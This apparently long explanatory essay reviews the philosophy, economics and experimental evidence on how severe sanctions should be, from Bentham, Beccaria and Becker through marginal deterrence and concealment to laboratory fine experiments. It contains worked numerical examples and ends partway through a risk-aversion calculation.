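# How Severe Should Sanctions Be? Evidence on Harsh Penalties for Minor Violations, and Its Use for Artificial Agents

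## What sanctions are for and the ways a harsh one can backfire

A sanction is a burden that an authority imposes on someone for breaking a rule. Fines, prison terms, school suspensions and account bans are all sanctions. Legal scholars and philosophers have long debated how severe sanctions should be, and criminologists, economists and psychologists have since tested many of the answers. People who set rules for AI agents now face the same question. These agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, and today they usually run on a large language model.

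Suppose a roadside camera photographs a driver going 11 km/h over the limit. One state fines the driver 200 dollars, while its neighbour takes away the driver's licence for life. The harsher penalty gives every driver a stronger reason to slow down, but it also gives a speeding driver a strong reason to claim that someone else was driving, and a police officer a reason to ignore the offence. We need evidence to tell which effect is larger, and the answer may differ from rule to rule.

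A sanction's severity is its size when imposed. Its certainty is the probability that the authority detects a violation and sanctions it. Multiplying certainty by severity gives the expected sanction, which is the average sanction per violation. A 10% chance of a 1,000 fine and a 50% chance of a 200 fine both have an expected sanction of 100 (0.10 × 1,000 and 0.50 × 200).

In *The Rationale of Punishment*, the English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham calculated how large a penalty must be to offset the gain from a crime when the offender might escape. If a crime brings in £10 and the offender has an even chance of escaping, a £10 penalty is equivalent to a certain loss of only £5, so the penalty must rise to £20. In general, the penalty must be at least the gain divided by the probability of punishment. If that probability is one in a hundred, the penalty for the same crime must be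 £1,000, so a small offence that is hard to detect can carry an enormous penalty. Gary Becker's 1968 economic argument for high fines builds on the same trade-off between severity and certainty.

The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a heavier one that leaves some hope of escape. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reads the modern evidence in much the same way, but adds that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than anything that follows. One explanation he offers is that an arrest damages a person's standing with family, friends and employers, whatever the sentence.

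### The purposes of a sanction

How severe a sanction should be depends on what it is for. The most familiar purpose is deterrence, which means preventing violations by threat. Criminologists call it general deterrence when the threat discourages people in general, and specific deterrence when the experience of being punished discourages a person from offending again. To deter, a sanction should be large enough to outweigh the gain from the violation, after allowing for the chance of escaping punishment. Beccaria called all severity beyond this "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical."

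Incapacitation prevents violations by removing the offender's ability to commit them, as prison does for crimes outside its walls. For this purpose, the right penalty depends on what the person would do next, so a compulsive shoplifter might get a longer term than someone who committed one grave crime and will never commit another. Bentham observed in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that an authority can seldom prevent people from doing harm without also preventing them from doing good. Where the offence is an abuse of some trust, he thought it less harmful to take away the trust. A related method, blocking, makes the forbidden action impossible, as when a speed limiter in the engine replaces a fine for speeding. Researchers who study groups of software agents call this regimentation.

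Retributivists judge a punishment by what the offender deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, last revised March 2026) distinguishes positive retributivism, which treats desert as a reason to punish, from negative retributivism, which only forbids punishing people who don't deserve it or punishing anyone more than they deserve. On either view, a lifetime ban for driving 11 km/h too fast is wrong even if it ends speeding.

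A sanction can also express a norm. On this account, punishment conveys to the offender and everyone else that the act was wrong. The same entry contrasts punishment with mere penalties such as parking tickets, which may deter without condemning anyone. If the size of a sanction signals how grave the wrong was, a ruinous sanction for a minor violation misrepresents its gravity and leaves the authority no way to mark a serious wrong as more serious.

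Many theorists combine these purposes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart justified punishment by its good effects but ruled out excessive punishment of the guilty even where it would work. On his view, a sanction must pass two tests, one of consequences and one of justice, and a harsh sanction can pass either while failing the other.

### Beccaria and Bentham on proportion

Proportionality is the principle that graver violations should get heavier sanctions. Beccaria described a scale of crimes, from acts that tend to dissolve society down to the smallest injustice against one person, with a matching scale of punishments. He argued that if two crimes of unequal harm carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from choosing the more harmful one when it brings them a greater benefit.

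Bentham agreed with the maxim but found it "more oracular than instructive" without an explanation of what the proportion consisted in. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* starts from four aims, in order: to prevent all offences; failing that, to steer people towards less harmful ones; to have offenders do no more harm than their purpose requires; and to achieve all this with as little suffering and expense as possible. It then gives thirteen rules. One is that the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. Another is that every additional portion of harm must carry an additional penalty, because a thief who faces the same punishment for stealing ten shillings as for five is not punished for taking the second five. A third is that the punishment must never exceed what the other rules require.

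A penalty too small to deter makes the offender suffer without protecting the public, and Bentham considered this a more dangerous error than excessive severity. But he also thought it was rarer. People quickly notice when a punishment is too weak, whereas excess is hard to see, and antipathy towards offenders pushes lawmakers towards severity. *The Rationale of Punishment* therefore urged greater precautions against undue severity.

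### How a harsh sanction can backfire

A harsher sanction backfires when it leads to more total harm, more violations or less cooperation with the rule than a milder one would. This can happen in several ways, involving offenders, bystanders, officials or people who never broke the rule.

The oldest worry about harsh penalties is that they can encourage worse offences. Bentham pointed out that if theft and theft with murder carry the same penalty, burglars have a motive to kill the people in the house, because killing makes the theft easier and capture less likely. Such a law lacks marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages someone from committing a worse offence instead of a lesser one. Even a graded scale can fail to provide it if the penalties for lesser offences are too high. Suppose theft carries ten years and a 50% chance of capture, while theft with murder carries twenty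 years but only a 20% chance of capture because the witness is dead. The expected sanction is five years for theft and four for theft with murder. If the penalty for theft were cut to two years, its expected sanction would fall to one year, and killing the witness would raise the burglar's expected sanction instead of lowering it.

Harsher sanctions make concealment more valuable to offenders, who may then put effort into hiding violations instead of avoiding them. Cutting the chance of detection from 10% to 5% saves an offender 10 on average when the fine is 200, and 500 when the fine is 10,000. In Queensland, Australia, a car's registered owner can transfer a camera fine by nominating another person as the driver. The state raised penalties in July 2022, and for driving 11–12 km/h over the limit it also raised the demerit points, which count towards licence suspension, from one to three.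 *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) found that nominations then rose for those offences where the camera often could not identify the driver, but not at speeds where the points stayed the same. Some nominations are truthful, but the pattern fits drivers shifting blame to protect their licences. A false nomination is a crime in Queensland, so a penalty for mild speeding can lead to a more serious offence.

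Harsh sanctions may drive away people who follow the rules, because any authority can punish them by mistake. If an authority wrongly sanctions one honest participant in a hundred, a penalty of 200 costs each honest participant 2 on average, and a penalty of 10,000 costs 100. At some point the activity is no longer worth the risk, and careful people leave first. Severe sanctions are also often harder to reverse. Bentham noted that an authority that discovers its mistake can compensate a wrongly fined person quite well and can spare a prisoner the rest of a sentence, but can do nothing for someone it has executed.

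Other people have to carry out the sanction, and they may refuse. Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* describes what happens when they do. People who dislike a punishment withhold their help in enforcing it, so it becomes less certain. Offences then increase, and lawmakers make up for the lost certainty with still more severity. For example, if a fine rises from 200 to 1,000 but witnesses and officials cooperate so much less that the chance of punishment drops from 50% to 5%, the expected fine falls from 100 to 50.

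Legitimacy is people's belief that an authority or rule is entitled to obedience. According to the social psychologist Tom Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, people who believe this obey partly from a sense of duty, without much regard to the risk of punishment, and are more willing to report crimes and serve on juries. He describes a spiral in which leaders overestimate the power of force, alienate the community with sanctions and get less compliance than they expected. Having lost the community's trust, they then see no alternative to harsher sanctions. Lawrence Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, argued that individuals may respond to a sanction with pride and offend more if they see it as unfair, have weak ties to whoever imposes it and refuse to acknowledge the shame. But severity is only one possible cause of lost legitimacy, because Tyler also reports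 that legitimacy depends far more on fair procedure than on outcomes. A heavy sanction after a fair hearing may therefore do less damage than a light one from a contemptuous official.

Finally, a sanction can do lasting damage to the person who receives it. A criminal conviction can restrict access to jobs, housing, public assistance and the vote long after the sentence ends, and it burdens families too. Some of these losses make it harder to live honestly. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) quotes a research review which found that prison has a "null or mildly criminogenic" effect on later offending compared with non-prison sanctions. The reviewers warned that this finding was not firm enough to guide policy, except to rebut claims that prison strongly deters prisoners from reoffending. The finding also does not show whether longer prison terms are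 worse than shorter ones, because it compares prison with other kinds of sanction.

*How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, a 2025 review, lists 13 mechanisms by which punishment may affect offending, five that reduce crime and eight that increase it. An earlier version by van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, *How Punishment Affects Crime*, groups some of them as delegitimizing, compliance-obstructing and offence-adapting. The evidence for many of the 13 is mixed and inconclusive. The counts also don't show whether punishment increases crime overall, since a single strong deterrent effect can outweigh several weak effects in the other direction.

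### A weak effect and a reverse effect

Writers often confuse the claim that severity adds little with the claim that it backfires. Nagin draws two curves of the crime rate against sentence length, which start at the same height when there is no sentence and meet again at today's sentence length. The first falls in a straight line, so a further increase in sentences reduces crime further. The second falls steeply and then flattens, so the same increase has almost no effect. Nagin thinks the evidence favours the second curve, but that curve never turns upward, as it would have to over some range for longer sentences to backfire.

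The flattening curve also means that short sanctions can matter a good deal. Nagin cites a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue court fines. The threat was unpleasant and close to certain, but it did not have to be drastic.

Most earlier reviewers had found little or no consistent evidence that harsher sentences reduce crime. Doob and Webster (2003), in *Sentence Severity and Crime*, went further and argued for accepting that severity has no effect on crime levels. This is still a weaker claim than saying that harsher sentences do harm. Sebba (1980), in *Mitigation of Sentence in Order To Deter?*, summarised studies of reoffending as showing that harsher sentences have either no effect or an adverse one.

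The claim that severity adds little and the claim that it backfires need different evidence. To show that severity adds little, a researcher needs an estimate close to zero and precise enough to rule out any benefit large enough to justify the harsher sanction. Failing to detect an effect is not enough, because a study that finds a 2% drop in violations, give or take 20 points, is compatible with both strong deterrence and serious backfire. To show backfire, a researcher has to find that outcomes were worse under the harsher sanction. This often means looking beyond the violation itself, since speeding could fall while hit-and-run driving rises. A third claim, that a severe sanction is unjust, does not depend on either result, because a punishment can work and still be undeserved.

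### What a good test compares

The cleanest test of severity compares harsher and milder penalties for the same violation, with the same likelihood of punishment, and lets chance or an arbitrary date decide who faces which penalty. Early studies, in the 1960s and 1970s, instead compared crime rates and punishments across American states. Nagin explains that their results showed little because they mixed deterrence with incapacitation and could not separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment. Dölling, Entorf and colleagues (2009), in *Is Deterrence Effective?*, analysed 700 studies of deterrence and found that the results depended partly on the research method.

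People must also know about the penalty before its size can change what they do. A year after Queensland raised its fines, 66.7% of surveyed drivers could not correctly identify the new lowest speeding bracket. The test must also run long enough to show whether the effect lasts. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until the public recognised that the risk of detection was still low. Offending then returned to its earlier level.

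Sherman noted that a sanction can increase compliance in the community while reducing it among the people who receive it, so a study of one group cannot stand in for a study of the other. Concealment is a harder problem because it distorts the count of violations. Drivers who pass their fines to a relative, for example, appear in the records to have reformed. Gauriot and Wisniewska dealt with this by measuring reoffending only among drivers whom fixed cameras had photographed from the front, where blame is hard to shift. Among those caught at 11–12 km/h over the limit, where both fines and points went up, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. The same reform also increased blame-shifting, so a study of only one of these outcomes would have made it look like a plain success or a plain failure.

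Even a full count of violations omits the losses that the sanctions themselves cause. In a mathematical model of populations that punish defectors, *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) shows that more cooperation need not bring more welfare, and that the gap between the two is widest at intermediate levels of punishment. Nagin reports a study by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok of California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction. The threat deterred crime, but Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the value of preventing those crimes.

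## Economic theory: the case for very high penalties and the reasons to stop short of them

Bentham's rule sets the penalty for a given chance of escape. In the 1960s economists began to ask what an authority should do when it can choose that chance as well, since it decides how many police, auditors or cameras to pay for. Their first answer was to make the penalty as heavy as possible and check very rarely, even for minor violations. Much of the later theory consists of reasons to stop short of this, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

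### Becker's argument

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as a choice like any other. A person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. The authority tries to minimise the total loss to society, which has three parts: the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. In symbols:

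L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

Here O is the number of offences, p the probability of conviction and f the size of the punishment. The term b is the loss to society from each unit of punishment an offender suffers. For a fine, b is close to zero, because the offender's loss is someone else's gain. For prison, b is above one, because society pays for guards and buildings on top of the prisoner's own loss.

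Suppose offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they respond only to the expected sanction. A city wants illegal parking to carry an expected sanction of 100. It can catch half of all offenders and fine each of them 200, or catch one in a hundred and fine each 10,000. The same number of drivers will park illegally either way. But if each percentage point of detection costs 50,000 a year in wardens and courts, the first policy costs 2.5 million and the second 50,000. Catching one offender in a thousand and fining each 100,000 would be cheaper still. Becker concluded that, on these assumptions, the loss to society is smallest when the probability of detection is close to zero and the fine is correspondingly high.

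Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the standard proof that no fine below an offender's entire wealth can be the best one. The authority can raise any such fine, cut spending on detection until the expected fine is back where it was, and keep the savings. The proof does not depend on how harmful the offence is, so it covers parking as well as fraud. They also show that the expected fine should be somewhat below the harm. People who are just on the point of offending gain about as much as others lose, so deterring them achieves almost nothing, while the extra detection costs money.

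Polinsky and Shavell also think that many real penalties are too low. American tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995 and usually added a penalty of 20% to the unpaid tax. A dollar of unpaid tax therefore cost the evader about two cents on average (0.017 × 1.20). Most parking fines were below 50 dollars. Authorities could double many such fines and check less often without reducing deterrence.

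Very few legal systems set penalties near the maximum, a puzzle that some economists call the "Becker conundrum", according to Davidson, Martin and Wilson (2012) in *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment-Proof Firms*. Becker did not recommend doing so either. He cited judges' experience and early statistical studies suggesting that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk. A rare, heavy penalty deters such people less than a frequent, light one with the same average, so the best penalty is no longer the largest possible.

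The proof also assumes that each offender chooses between one offence and none, and that courts convict just as readily whatever the penalty. It assumes that innocent people are never fined, that guilty people never hide, and that a fine only moves money from one person to another. Economists have since dropped these assumptions one at a time.

### When offenders can choose a worse offence

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, used Beccaria's concern about equal penalties to argue against Becker. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, Stigler wrote, "he had just as well take $5,000." A maximal penalty for every offence removes any incentive to commit a lesser crime instead of a greater one, which Stigler called marginal deterrence.

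Suppose an authority detects 10% of offences, small or large. Person X would gain 120 from a small offence or 180 from a large one, and person Y would gain 50 or 60. The table shows each person's gain from each offence minus the expected sanction.

| Penalty for small / large offence | X, small | X, large | Y, small | Y, large | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 20 | 80 | −50 | −40 | X commits the large offence, Y commits none |
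| 300 / 1,000 | 90 | 80 | 20 | −40 | X and Y both commit the small offence |

The harsh schedule stops Y, but X commits the large offence. If the penalty for the small offence is cut to 300, X switches to the small offence, but Y commits it too.

Which schedule is better depends on the harms and on how many people resemble X. If the small offence causes 100 units of harm and the large one 500, the lenient schedule prevents 400 units for every X and adds 100 for every Y, so it reduces total harm if more than a fifth of these people resemble X. If the large offence causes only 150 units, the lenient schedule prevents just 50 for every X, and more than two thirds would have to resemble X. This calculation leaves out the offenders' gains. Becker would count them as a benefit to society, but Stigler doubted that society places any positive value on what someone gets out of murder or arson.

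No penalty for the small offence can both stop Y, which takes more than 500, and draw X away from the large offence, which takes less than 400. This conflict arises because the penalty for the large offence is capped at 1,000. If the authority could raise that penalty to 1,200, it could set the penalty for the small offence at 550. X would then prefer the small offence, gaining 65 from it compared with 60 from the large one, and Y would lose 5 by offending. Marginal deterrence therefore calls for leniency towards minor violations mainly where penalties for serious ones have reached a ceiling. The ceiling may be an offender's wealth, a legal limit or the harshest punishment a society will tolerate.

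Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar result in a model with two harmful acts. The worse act carries the maximum fine, and the expected fine for the lesser act should be below the harm it does. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) let offenders choose among many levels of harm, and the authority monitors all of them at the same rate. They find that penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

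Cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, are a practical example. The European Union caps a firm's fine at 10% of its yearly turnover, partly to avoid bankrupting it, and critics argue that this is too low to stop cartels from forming. *Antitrust Enforcement and Marginal Deterrence* (Houba, Motchenkova and Wen, 2011) works out the best schedule of fines under such a cap. That schedule makes a small overcharge more profitable for the cartel than a large one, so customers lose less. In the paper's model, raising the minimum fine makes society worse off because the cartel then gains less by keeping its overcharge small.

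### Whether marginal deterrence requires proportional penalties

Offenders respond to the expected sanction, so an authority can deter graver offences more strongly by detecting them more often, without the higher penalties that Beccaria and Bentham thought necessary. In the example, it could keep the penalty at 1,000 for both offences and detect 5.5% of small ones and 12% of large ones. The expected sanctions would be 55 and 120. X would choose the small offence and Y would choose none, as they would with penalties of 550 and 1,200.

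Steven Shavell proved a general version of this in 1992. If the authority punishes by fines and can set the detection rate separately for each of the two offences, the best fine for both is the maximum, and differences in detection rates provide the marginal deterrence. The more harmful offence need not have the higher detection rate, because the best rates depend on how much different people gain from each offence.

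Often, though, an authority cannot check for each violation separately. A police officer at the roadside sees people who litter, speed or run red lights, and a tax auditor finds large and small errors in the same return. Polinsky and Shavell call this general enforcement. The authority has to check often enough to deter the most serious violations, and the best fine for each lesser violation is then its harm divided by the resulting probability of detection. If that probability is 10%, the fine is 200 for a harm of 20 and 5,000 for a harm of 500. Raising the fine for littering to the maximum would not let the city save money by cutting patrols, because fewer patrols would weaken deterrence of offences whose fines are already at the maximum.

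Proportional penalties help deterrence when one set of checks covers many offences, and are less necessary when each offence has its own checks. Retributivists would object to equal penalties for unequal wrongs in both cases.

### Courts that hesitate to convict

Becker mentioned in passing that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, modeled this idea. A court that must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt will require more certainty when a wrongful conviction would do more harm. Suppose a juror counts acquitting a guilty person as a loss of 100 and convicting an innocent person as a loss equal to the penalty, s. Convicting is then better only if the probability of guilt exceeds s/(s + 100). The juror needs to be 75% sure if the penalty is 300 and 90% sure if it is 900.

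Suppose that the probability of conviction therefore falls as the penalty rises, and equals 0.5 − 0.0004s. The expected sanction is then:

0.5s − 0.0004s²

The expected sanction stops rising where its slope, 0.5 − 0.0008s, reaches zero, which is at s = 625. There the court convicts 25% of offenders and the expected sanction is about 156. At a penalty of 1,000 the court convicts only 10%, and the expected sanction drops to 100. A penalty of 250 gives the same expected sanction, because the court then convicts 40%. Raising the penalty from 625 to 1,000 therefore makes the offence more attractive. Andreoni concluded that maximal penalties for every offence may encourage crime.

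The size of the effect depends on how sharply convictions fall as the penalty rises. A higher penalty still raises the expected sanction as long as a 1% increase in the penalty reduces the probability of conviction by less than 1%. If the probability were 0.5 − 0.0001s, the expected sanction would peak at a penalty of 2,500 instead of 625, and a penalty of 1,000 would deter far more than one of 625. We need evidence on how juries and prosecutors behave to know which case is closer to reality. The argument also applies only where someone has discretion over whether to impose the penalty. An automatic camera issues fines regardless of their size, although the officials who run it may hesitate.

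### Penalties that fall on the innocent

The risk of driving honest people away puts an upper limit on severity. Suppose sellers in a market each gain w from trading honestly, and could gain a further g by breaking a rule. The authority sanctions a violator with probability p and an honest seller with probability e, the false-positive rate. With a penalty of s, an honest seller expects w − es and a violator expects w + g − ps. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when:

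w − es ≥ w + g − ps, which means s ≥ g/(p − e)

This is a lower bound on severity, and it exists only if the authority sanctions violators more often than honest sellers. An honest seller will also leave the market if trading there costs more than it brings in. To keep honest sellers, the penalty must satisfy:

w − es ≥ 0, which means s ≤ w/e

The table uses a gain from cheating of 50, a gain from honest trade of 20 and a detection rate of 30%.

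| False-positive rate | Lowest penalty that makes honesty pay | Highest penalty that honest sellers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 172 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 400 |
| 10% | 250 | 200 |

False positives raise the lower bound on the penalty and reduce the upper one. Once the false-positive rate exceeds pw/(g + w), which is about 8.6% here, no penalty meets both conditions. The authority then has to detect violations more accurately, make cheating less profitable or make honest trade more rewarding.

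A penalty above the upper bound can also drive out honest sellers while some of the worst offenders stay. Suppose the false-positive rate is 5% and the penalty is 500. An honest seller expects to lose 5 by trading (20 − 25), and so leaves. A seller who could gain 150 by cheating expects to come out 20 ahead (20 + 150 − 150), and so stays.

Polinsky and Shavell show, however, that mistakes alone do not refute Becker's argument. In their basic model the best fine is still the maximum, because an authority can wrongly sanction only the people it checks. If it checks half as often, p and e both halve, and both bounds double. A fine twice as large then costs an honest seller no more on average than before. The upper bound therefore limits an authority that raises its penalties without checking less.

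The case for very high fines weakens when people dislike risk. Honest people usually far outnumber violators, and they all face a small chance of a ruinous fine by mistake. Sparing them that risk can justify a much lower fine. People may also take too many precautions to avoid a wrongful sanction. A driver who fears that a speed camera is inaccurate, for example, may drive well below the limit.

Stigler added that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence, because people who may be punished anyway have less to gain from obeying. Wrongful convictions also reduce public confidence in the authority, an effect the two bounds leave out. Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, found that taking wrongful convictions into account can make the best penalty jump at some level of harm instead of rising smoothly, so the best penalties need not be proportional to harm.

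### Offenders who hide

Becker's argument assumes that the authority sets the probability of detection, but offenders can change it too. The economist Arun Malik analysed this in 1990 and found that the best fine may then be below the maximum.

Suppose an offender can spend 60 on concealment to reduce the chance of detection from 10% to 2%. This saves 8% of the penalty on average, so it is worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 750. At a penalty of 700, the offender spends nothing on concealment and faces an expected sanction of 70. At 1,000, the offender spends 60 and faces an expected sanction of 20, for a total burden of 80. The higher penalty deters slightly more, but the authority catches 2% of those who still offend instead of 10%, and collects an average of 20 per offence instead of 70. The 60 spent on concealment benefits nobody, so fines are no longer the nearly costless transfer that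 Becker described.

In this example, concealment makes severity wasteful but doesn't make it backfire, because a heavier penalty still increases the offender's total burden. Severity can backfire only if the hiding itself causes harm. For example, a driver may flee after a crash and leave an injured person without help, or a company may keep quiet about a chemical leak while it spreads.

A discount for confession can reduce the problem. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a 1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection. If people who report themselves pay only 99, they are better off reporting, and deterrence hardly changes. The authority saves on detection and can contain a leak early. The discount has to be larger where hiding is easy. The offender who can hide for 60 bears a total burden of 80, so he would confess only if the fine for doing so were below 80.

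Harsher penalties may also lead offenders to spend more on lawyers or bribes. Becker pointed out that people with high earnings lose more from a prison term of a given length, so they have more reason to spend on planning, lawyers, appeals and even bribes. A heavier fine also raises the amount an offender would pay an official to stay silent. If offenders can bribe their way out for half the fine, a fine of 100 deters only as much as an honestly enforced fine of 50.

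### Risk and limited wealth

A certain loss of 100 and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 are equal on average, but a risk-averse person prefers the certain loss. Becker thought that risk aversion strengthened his case, because a rare, ruinous fine deters such people more than a certain fine of the same average amount, so the authority can check even less often. Polinsky and Shavell object that the risk itself harms everyone who still offends. Suppose a 0.5% chance of a 10,000 fine feels as bad as a certain fine of 100. The state then collects an average of 50 per offence, but offenders are as badly off as if they had paid 100, and nobody receives the other 50. If this loss is larger than the savings on detection, a smaller fine with more frequent checks is better.

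Polinsky and Shavell first argued in 1979 that an authority should take account of the risk offenders bear, for acts that are sometimes worth doing despite the harm, such as breaking a contract and paying for it. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) extended the argument to acts that society wants nobody to commit, such as tax evasion. In one of its examples, each act does harm of 1. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from it, the tenth would gain 1, and everyone starts with wealth of 12. Deterring that tenth person would cost too much, so some people keep offending and bear the risk. The best fine is 9.84, although the authority could charge about 11.9. If these people did not mind risk, the best fine would be everything they had.

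In another example, Kaplow assumed that detection was much cheaper. The best policy was then to deter everyone with the maximum fine, which caused no suffering because nobody had to pay it. Risk aversion therefore favours moderation only if some people will still be sanctioned, either because they offend despite the penalty or because the authority makes mistakes. Kaplow also doubted that risk aversion could justify very low fines, since slightly raising a small fine adds hardly any risk. It is a reason not to ruin people over a parking offence, but little reason to prefer a 50-dollar ticket to a 100-dollar one.

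Prison can work differently because the first months may hurt most. The stigma comes at once, and people care less about years in the distant future. Suppose one year in prison feels like a loss of 10 and five years feel like a loss of 30. A 30% chance of one year then deters as well as a 10% chance of five years, since each has an expected loss of 3. But the first policy uses 0.3 years of prison per offence and the second uses 0.5. Long, rare sentences save money on police but cost more in prisons, so Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best sentence may be below the maximum. This fits Nagin's flattening curve, on which longer sentences add little deterrence.

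A fine can't take more than a person has, so someone with 500 loses the same amount from a fine of 1,000 as from a fine of a million. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below that of most people. Suppose an act does harm of 100 and the authority detects 10% of cases. A fine of 1,000 makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Fining a rich person 50,000 would raise the expected fine to 5,000 and deter acts that benefit that person far more than they harm others. This is a problem when a company sometimes has good reason to exceed a limit, but much less so for acts with no social value, because nothing is lost by deterring them.

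Heavy fines can also distort borrowing. Davidson and colleagues studied firms that borrow to produce and may secretly ignore a regulation. When a fine bankrupts a firm, its lenders bear part of the loss. A firm that expects to go bankrupt if caught therefore does not bear the full cost of borrowing, and it borrows too much. Lenders cannot tell which firms are breaking the rule, so they charge every firm a higher interest rate. The authority should inspect often and keep fines low enough for violators to pay when inspections are cheap, but Becker's heavy fines can still be the better choice when inspections are expensive.

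### Noisy monitoring and punishments that end

The sanctions discussed so far are single payments or sentences. In many groups, members deal with each other repeatedly and usually punish someone who breaks the rules by no longer cooperating with them. The strongest such threat is to stop cooperating forever. In Houba and colleagues' model of cartels, firms hold their agreement together by threatening to end cooperation permanently if any firm undercuts the agreed price. Because the firms can see each other's prices perfectly, none of them undercuts, so the threat is never carried out and costs them nothing.

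In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel whose firms agree to limit production but cannot see each other's output, only the market price. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly produced too much or that demand was weak. When the price falls below a set level, all the firms increase production for a fixed number of periods, which lowers their profits, and then return to the agreement. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms still have to go through with these price wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

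A simple example shows why such punishments should end. Suppose each member gains 10 per period from cooperation and nothing while it is suspended. In each period, the chance of an alarm is 5% if everyone complies, which would be a false alarm, and 30% if someone cheats. Cheating once brings an extra 9, and members value later periods as much as the present one.

If every alarm suspends cooperation for five periods, the members cooperate for 20 periods on average between suspensions. They therefore cooperate 80% of the time and earn an average of 8 per period. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm by 25 percentage points, and each alarm means losing five periods of 8, or 40. The expected loss from cheating is 10 (0.25 × 40), which exceeds the gain of 9. Four periods would be too short, because the expected loss would be only about 8.3. A suspension of 20 periods would also deter cheating,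 but the members would then cooperate only half of the time. With a permanent suspension, cooperation would end after 20 periods on average even if nobody cheated.

The best punishment is therefore the shortest one that still deters cheating. With more accurate monitoring, harsher threats do less damage because false alarms trigger them less often. A larger gain from cheating calls for longer suspensions.

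An authority that can identify individuals can also use their records to deal with noise. Stigler compared sentencing to statistical sampling, since a first offence may be almost an accident, while a long record is better evidence of how a person is likely to behave. With the same error rates as above, an alarm is six times as likely for a cheat as for an honest member (30% against 5%). If errors are independent, two alarms in a row are 36 times as likely (9% against 0.25%). A light sanction for the first alarm and a heavier one for the second therefore puts most of the severity on people who probably did break the rule. The calculation fails if the same error recurs, as when a faulty camera misreads the same number plate every day. A rising scale of sanctions would then punish an innocent driver more heavily each time.

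## Laboratory experiments on the size and the likelihood of a fine

Becker's choice between rare, heavy fines and frequent, light ones depends on how people respond to each. Crime statistics show this only roughly, because many offences never enter the records and researchers have to guess what risk offenders thought they were taking. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets both the fine and the chance of an inspection, and can see every violation.

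Participants in these experiments receive money and can earn or keep more by breaking a rule, for example by misreporting a result or skipping a safety payment. The experimenter inspects at random and fines any violators found. To compare severity with certainty, the experimenter raises one and lowers the other so that the expected fine stays the same. If more people comply when they face a 10% chance of a $20 fine than a 20% chance of a $10 fine, severity is the stronger deterrent. The comparison shows only which of the two deters more, so severity may still deter even if it is weaker than certainty.

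### Experiments that announce the odds

In *Punishment in a Regulatory Setting*, Anderson and Stafford (2003) used a public goods game, in which each group member decides how much money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. A free rider keeps the money and still shares in the fund. Anderson and Stafford varied the size and likelihood of a fine for free riding. Compliance rose with the expected fine in both one-off and repeated play, and the size of the fine had a larger effect than its likelihood.

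A simpler experiment, in which participants decided alone, gave the same ranking. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, asked 139 students in Queensland to choose in each of 30 rounds between paying a known cost to comply with a regulation and risking a fine. One round, drawn at random, determined their pay. Complying cost $5 in all seven rounds shown in the table.

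| Expected fine | Chance of inspection | Fine | Share who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 20% | $20.00 | 33% |
| $4 | 40% | $10.00 | 49% |
| $4 | 60% | $6.67 | 17% |
| $4 | 80% | $5.00 | 17% |
| $6 | 30% | $20.00 | 79% |
| $6 | 60% | $10.00 | 81% |
| $6 | 80% | $7.50 | 68% |

Compliance was lowest where fines were small and inspections frequent, although the largest fine did not always work best. Friesen made ten comparisons between a larger fine and a smaller one with more frequent inspections, in rounds where complying cost more than the expected fine. Compliance was significantly lower under the smaller fine in six comparisons and significantly higher in one. One of the largest differences occurred when the expected fine was $10 and complying cost $11: 72% complied under the largest of three fines and only 30% under the smallest. When complying cost less than the expected fine, the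 combination of fine size and inspection frequency usually made no significant difference.

Friesen's explanation is risk aversion. Before the main task, the students chose between safer and riskier lotteries, and their choices showed that 83% were risk-averse and only 4% liked risk. To see why this matters, suppose someone has $25 and values money by its square root, so each extra dollar means a little less. Paying $5 to comply gives a value of √20, or about 4.47. Violating gives:

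- 0.8 × √25 + 0.2 × √5 ≈ 4.45, with a 20% chance of a $20 fine
- 0.2 × √25 + 0.8 × √20 ≈ 4.58, with an 80% chance of a $5 fine

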